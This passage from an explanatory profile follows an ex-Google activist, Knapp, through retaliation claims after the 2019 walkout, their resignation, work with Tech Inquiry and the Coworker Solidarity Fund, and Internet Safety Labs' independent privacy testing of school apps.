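Whittaker led Google's Open Research group and had taken part in the resistance to Maven and Dragonfly. She wrote that Google told her she could stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics, including at the AI Now Institute, which she had co-founded outside the company. Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, wrote that she learned two months after the walkout that she would be demoted. She said Google later told her to take medical leave although she was not sick, and that it investigated and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer.

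Google denied retaliating against either Stapleton or Whittaker. On May 1 employees held a sit-in to protest retaliation, and a couple of hundred people gathered in New York to describe what they said had happened to them. *Google walkout organizer leaves company after claims of retaliation* (Youn, 2019) reported that Stapleton left at the end of May, and SiliconANGLE's *Google employee involved with walkout protest leaves the company* (2019) reported that Whittaker left in July.

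Knapp had watched this closely. They told Decrypted that it was a test of whether the company could get rid of "troublemakers" while everyone else looked on. They said yes when asked whether they felt targeted, and counted themselves as a member of that group. They thought the company's tactics showed desperation. But they said that the previous year's activism had "absolutely" been worth it, and that Google still did some good in the world. Asked how much longer they would stay, they said that "everybody reaches their moment".

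### The resignation post

Knapp's moment came in September. They announced their departure on the publishing site Medium on a Monday, probably September 16, 2019.

According to Business Insider, Knapp wrote in the post that they had once believed Google's support for employee action was "heartfelt rather than public-relations posturing". They changed their mind over time, partly because Google's leaders took up secretive projects such as the Chinese search engine. By the end they were telling colleagues not to trust the company's apologies: "When Google apologizes for things, they're sorry they got caught." This judgment was harsher than the one they had given Decrypted a few months earlier.

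Other Google employees were also losing confidence in the company's leaders. In Google's annual staff survey, which leaked in February 2019, 74 percent of respondents expressed confidence in Pichai and the management team, down 18 percentage points from the year before. Even so, Knapp's view was probably a minority one.

Knapp gave burnout as a reason for leaving, writing that they "just can't take it anymore". They also wrote that they "believe retaliation occurred", but gave no specifics. They called their greatest achievements at Google "the communities I've built and defended", and urged colleagues to stand by their own communities. They wrote that more people were working for change than when Knapp had started, and compared the movement to a relay race that its members would "win together", even if some of them had dropped out before the end. They planned to rest for some months and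 then make activism their full-time job.

Their later USENIX biography describes the same experience more mildly, saying that trying to change the system from within "left much to be desired".

### How strong is the retaliation claim?

US labor law forbids employers from punishing workers for acting together over their working conditions. A worker who claims retaliation has to show that they did something the law protects, that the employer knew about it, and that the employer treated them worse because of it.

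Knapp could probably have shown the first two, because the harassment petition was about working conditions, executives met its organizers, and Knapp's shareholder speeches were public. But Knapp did not give the details needed to show the rest: what Google did to them, when, who decided it and what reason they were given. Without those details, outsiders cannot check whether Google treated Knapp differently from colleagues who stayed quiet, or had some other reason for what it did.

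One possible clue comes from the Decrypted interview, in which Knapp said that human resources had told an employee to step back from internal mailing lists. By Knapp's account, when the employee asked whether this was an order, human resources said it was only a suggestion, but then tried to get the employee to confirm in writing that it had been an order. It is unclear whether this happened to Knapp or to someone they knew. They gave it as an example of the small things that people working for change at Google had gone through. Such pressure could discourage someone from organizing, but on its own it would be a fairly weak case of retaliation, and Knapp did not say they were referring to it in the post.

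People leaving a company may stay silent for innocent reasons, such as to protect colleagues, avoid a legal fight or stop thinking about it. Knapp is not known to have brought a legal complaint, and no court or labor agency is known to have ruled on their claim. Google had not replied to Business Insider's request for comment when the article appeared, but companies often miss reporters' deadlines, so its lack of reply is not evidence of who was right.

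Google did answer Stapleton's similar claim, telling Gizmodo that its employee relations team had investigated thoroughly and "found no evidence of retaliation". It also said her managers had supported her and given her a team culture award for her role in the walkout. The award is some evidence that management was not hostile, but Google was investigating itself, and its statement does not explain why a demotion came up. Even a firm finding in Stapleton's case would not settle Knapp's, which involved a different job and perhaps different managers.

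In November 2019 Google fired four employees, several of them active in protests, saying they had broken its data-security rules. A year later, the National Labor Relations Board issued a complaint alleging that Google had interfered with organizing. These events make it easier to believe that Google sometimes punished activists, but Knapp's own claim, though plausible, remains unproven.

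## Work after Google: funds for workers and software safety testing

Knapp planned to rest after resigning and then become a full-time activist, Business Insider reported. They wanted to work on advertising-privacy legislation, which followed from their job at Google. They also planned to join Jack Poulson, the scientist who had resigned over Dragonfly, at a new nonprofit called Tech Inquiry, and to advise activists across the technology industry.

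The legislation had no publicly known result. Knapp continued to support activists, mostly through a different organization, the Coworker Solidarity Fund. They also returned to working on privacy, and by June 2024 they were Technology Director at Internet Safety Labs (ISL), which tests software instead of lobbying for laws about it.

### Tech Inquiry

According to a Fast Company profile that the campaign group ACRE republished, Poulson formed Tech Inquiry in the summer of 2019 with Knapp, the anti-surveillance advocate Liz O'Sullivan, the technology consultant Shauna Gordon-McKeon and Laura Nolan, who had quit Google over Maven. If that date is right, Knapp was probably involved before leaving Google in September.

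Knapp's formal role at Tech Inquiry is unclear. LittleSis, a database of connections between influential people and organizations, lists them under its leadership and staff but gives no dates. The same entry wrongly calls Knapp the chair of the Coworker Solidarity Fund (they chair one of its committees), so it is weak evidence of their exact position. The role was probably unpaid at first, because Tech Inquiry relied entirely on volunteers in its early years. It took no money from corporations or from foundations linked to technology billionaires, and most of its donors were individuals giving $50 a month.

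The group soon changed direction. Poulson told Lucas Maaser of the International Peace Bureau in an interview that for the first year or so it concentrated on talking to journalists. It then began investigating government contracts through procurement records and freedom-of-information requests. Part of the reason was money, since the serious support for workers that Knapp had said they were joining to provide would have taken "a lot more resources than we tend to have".

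Knapp suspected that Maven had continued on Google's public cloud. Tech Inquiry found that the program did continue after Google left. One contractor, ECS Federal, managed three contracts involving 33 technology companies. In a single year, Microsoft received $31.6 million and Clarifai, a small AI company, received $25.2 million. However, these figures don't show that anyone ran the program on Google's cloud.

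Poulson described something similar at the US border. According to a contract document his group obtained, a reseller called Thundercat Technology planned to use Google Cloud's AI to process thermal images from surveillance equipment. The head of Google Cloud denied this. It is not known whether Knapp worked on either investigation.

### The Coworker Solidarity Fund

Vanian (2022) reported in *Big Tech workers at their breaking point are using a new arsenal* that after the clashes at Google, Liz Fong-Jones conceived the fund, which gives cash to workplace organizers. She put in $100,000 from stock options she cashed out when she left the company in 2019. She did not want to manage a large pool of money alone, so she went to Coworker.org, which had advised the earlier campaign against harassment. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic fund that eBay's founder established, gave $350,000 to help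 with startup costs.

The Coworker Solidarity Fund's own history dates the idea for the fund to 2019, when a group of tech workers who had seen or experienced retaliation approached Coworker.org. The history does not name the workers, so it is unclear whether Knapp was one of them. The fund became a separate nonprofit in 2020 and began taking applications that December.

Knapp chairs the Tech Worker Committee, and Laurence Berland, an organizer whom Google dismissed, is co-chair. The other members listed by the Coworker Solidarity Fund include Cher Scarlett, who helped lead a protest movement at Apple, and an Amazon worker organizing in the Carolinas. The committee advises on who should be eligible, how to pay out the money and what new programs to try. Knapp is not on the fund's board, whose president is Fong-Jones.

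Stipends from the Tech Workers Fund are open to people who work or have worked for a technology company, directly or through a contractor, in any kind of job. Applicants must be acting with coworkers to improve conditions in the industry. They must also be adults with a US bank account and a Social Security or taxpayer number, and can receive only one stipend. The committee decides whether a company counts as a technology company based on how the media describe it, how it describes itself in public filings, and how much influence its leaders have in the industry.

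The application has four questions, each with a 50-word limit, and applicants can also upload evidence of activism. Staff check eligibility, then assess the application with committee members. Applicants who pass this stage have a phone call of up to half an hour. Recipients owe nothing in return. The fund suggests spending the money on things like legal fees for a labor complaint, travel to a meeting, or a phone that the employer doesn't control.

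The committee has a lot of discretion. It can consider whether an applicant's actions fit the fund's values, which include liberation from "white supremacy, patriarchy, and other systems of oppression", and anything else it thinks relevant. Its members may well know some of the applicants, and they can use what they already know about them. A conservative employee who organized colleagues against diversity programs might therefore meet every formal requirement and still be refused. As a private fund, it is entitled to choose its causes, but it is meant for a particular kind of activist.

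The standard stipend is $2,500. By January 2022, Vanian reported, the fund had raised about $550,000 and given $140,000 to 56 people. One of them was Jordan Flowers, an Amazon warehouse worker in New York who was on disability leave and struggling to cover rent and medical bills. He said the money let him travel to more rallies. Vanian compared such funds to the strike funds that unions use to support members who aren't being paid. The comparison is only partly apt, because a single $2,500 payment can cover an emergency but can't replace wages for long.

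The Coworker Solidarity Fund says it has now given a total of over $900,000 to more than 300 workers. It says many of them won historic victories in their workplaces, but it doesn't say how many victories there were or provide a way to tell how much the stipends contributed to them.

The fund's revenue fell from $1.4 million in 2022 to $248,000 in 2023, then rose to $316,000 in 2024, according to Grantable's *Coworker Solidarity Fund*, a summary of its tax filings. Spending peaked at almost $1.1 million in 2023 and fell to $217,000 in 2024. Over those three years the fund spent about $1.87 million, roughly twice what it says it has paid out in stipends since it began. Much of the rest presumably went to staff and to the coaching and training it offers along with the stipends.

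In 2026 the Coworker Solidarity Fund's *Worker Funds* page listed all six of its funds as closed, marked "Will Reopen Soon": those for technology workers, Amazon workers, Starbucks workers, nurses in Asheville, workers affected by Hurricane Helene, and Google employees affected by the firings that followed protests over Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government. The technology fund reopens when donations cover five stipends, or $12,500. The organization held $293,000 in assets at the end of 2024, which would pay for many more than five. Either that money was committed elsewhere or already spent, or there were too few people to review applications, which the fund also considers before reopening.

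### Privacy as a kind of product safety

ISL began as the Me2B Alliance, a group that wrote standards for respectful technology. It took its present name in May 2022, according to Internet Safety Labs' *News & Press*, and turned to testing software as a product. The Internet Society Foundation has been a major funder, with grants of $100,000 in 2021 and $500,000 in 2023. It is unclear when Knapp joined.

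The *About Us* page of Internet Safety Labs (ISL) argues that software never acquired the safety standards that telephones, cars and televisions did soon after people started buying them. ISL calls itself the first independent lab to test software for safety. It wants to agree on a list of the harms software can do, write standards and check products against them.

Knapp presented this approach to privacy engineers at a USENIX conference in June 2024. In the abstract of the 20-minute talk, *Why "Safety"?*, Knapp (2024) proposed that privacy experts could benefit from the concept of safety, and that thinking in terms of safety helps ISL measure it. The talk also covered how the lab develops its standards and scoring rules and collects data.

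The change of word matters because much privacy practice depends on consent. A company publishes a policy, the user taps "agree", and whatever the policy describes then counts as acceptable. A safety tester examines what the product does and how much harm it could cause, whether or not anyone agreed to it. This approach suits school apps particularly well because children have little choice about using an app their school requires.

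The comparison with cars has limits. Engineers can measure the force on a crash-test dummy and relate it to injuries, but harm from data depends on who receives it and what they later do with it, which may be nothing. ISL therefore scores risks, and someone has to judge how risky each recipient is.

### How an app gets its label

ISL's main collection of apps comes from a study of American schools. According to slides published by USENIX from a talk by Knapp's colleagues, the lab chose 13 schools in each state and in Washington, DC, 663 in all. Researchers searched the schools' websites for technology the schools required or recommended, and identified 1,722 apps. They collected more than 88,000 data points about the apps and recorded network traffic from 1,357 of them.

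There are two main ways to find out where an app might send data. One is to look at its software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code from other companies for tasks such as advertising or notifications. The other is to run the app and record which internet addresses it contacts. The results can differ because an app may include an SDK it doesn't use, or contact companies that can't be identified from its list of SDKs.

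ISL then scores what it finds using three "risk dictionaries", which cover companies, SDKs and subdomains (specific addresses within a website, such as ads.example.com). It scores each entry from -1 (lowest risk) to -4 (highest risk) and publishes the scoring rules for each dictionary. These scores help determine the app's overall rating, which runs from "Some Risk" to "Very High Risk", with no "safe" rating.

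Internet Safety Labs publishes its labels in App Microscope, a free search tool it launched in 2023. Each label has three levels of detail, for readers ranging from worried parents to regulators.

Suppose, for example, that a school's reading app contains an advertising SDK. A tester opens the app, reads a few pages and records the traffic, which goes to the developer's server and to two subdomains belonging to an advertising company. ISL looks up the company and the subdomains in its dictionaries and finds that they score -4. A parent sees the app's overall rating and the advertising company's name in the high-risk group. A regulator could examine the details and compare them with the promises in the developer's privacy policy.

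Apple and Google also put privacy labels on apps, but developers fill these in themselves, and researchers have found many of them inaccurate. ISL's labels have the advantage of being based on tests by people who did not make the app. In the school study, 96 percent of the apps sent student data to third parties, including advertisers. In 2022 the lab also identified Pushwoosh, an SDK it considered highly risky, and Reuters reported on it.

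People often misunderstand Apple's labels too, and independent testing doesn't fix that. A parent who learns that a required app is "High Risk" may not know what to do.

### What a label can miss

A test records only what the app did during the test. If the tester never opened the chat feature, its traffic will not appear. ISL warns that its lists of companies receiving data are incomplete because testing varied from app to app. Apps can also behave differently in countries with different privacy laws or for users of different ages, so ISL's volunteer inspectors record where they tested, and some test as both a child and an adult. A label can become out of date whenever the app is updated.

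The test also cannot track data after it reaches the first recipient. Fast Company's profile of Tech Inquiry described how X-Mode Social collected location data from apps including Muslim Pro, a prayer app, and later won a $200,000 contract to supply location data to the Defense Intelligence Agency. A network test might have detected the prayer app contacting X-Mode, but it could not have revealed the contract, which went through another company. Tech Inquiry traced the contract through government records. The two organizations' methods complement each other, though there is no sign that Knapp or anyone else has combined them.

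The labels also cover less than the word "safety" suggests. They are mostly about privacy, so an app with a good rating may still show children disturbing content or keep them up at night.

### Safetypedia and the problem of scale

According to *Safetypedia* (LeVasseur and Simpson, 2025), ISL wants current labels for all of the more than 5 million mobile apps by 2029. It has tried automation and crowdsourcing to reach this goal. In late 2024 it started a pilot called Safetypedia, which trains volunteers to inspect apps.

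Internet Safety Labs (2025) reported early results in slides that name Knapp, although Knapp's role in the project is unclear. The 25 participants included university students, lawyers and privacy activists, and needed no software expertise. Seven of them became certified inspectors. Together they inspected 161 apps, including 112 retests and 49 new apps.

The inspections turned up 202 companies and 318 subdomains that ISL had not seen before, about two new subdomains per app. Someone has to research and score each of these. ISL said it had underestimated both the revisions to its risk scoring and the effect of processing data by hand. Volunteers can collect the data, but they create more work for the lab's small staff.

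The goal of labeling 5 million apps by the end of 2029 looks out of reach at anything close to this pace. Meeting it would mean labeling about 3,000 apps a day from mid-2025, before any retesting. In 2026 App Microscope still had labels for just over 1,700 apps, about as many as when it launched. A smaller target, such as keeping labels current for the apps that schools require, would be more achievable and would still reach a lot of children.

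### The case for independent oversight

On ISL's website, Knapp says they work there because they want industry and government held accountable for the harms of the tools these institutions build and deploy. They write that "independent oversight is part of building a future people can live in". The statement is about technology in general and does not mention AI. Knapp is not known to have published a view on AI since 2019, when they spoke about biased systems and drone surveillance.

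Unlike Google's employees, ISL's staff do not need a company's permission to test an app or publish the result. The lab also says it refuses funding that would compromise its impartiality. Knapp has a history with Google, whose apps ISL also labels, but outsiders can use the published scoring rules to check for unfair treatment.

ISL cannot force anyone to change a product. Its findings have an effect only if a school drops an app, a regulator opens a case or a developer gets embarrassed. Testing is a useful part of oversight, but the accountability Knapp wants would also require someone with the authority to act on the results.
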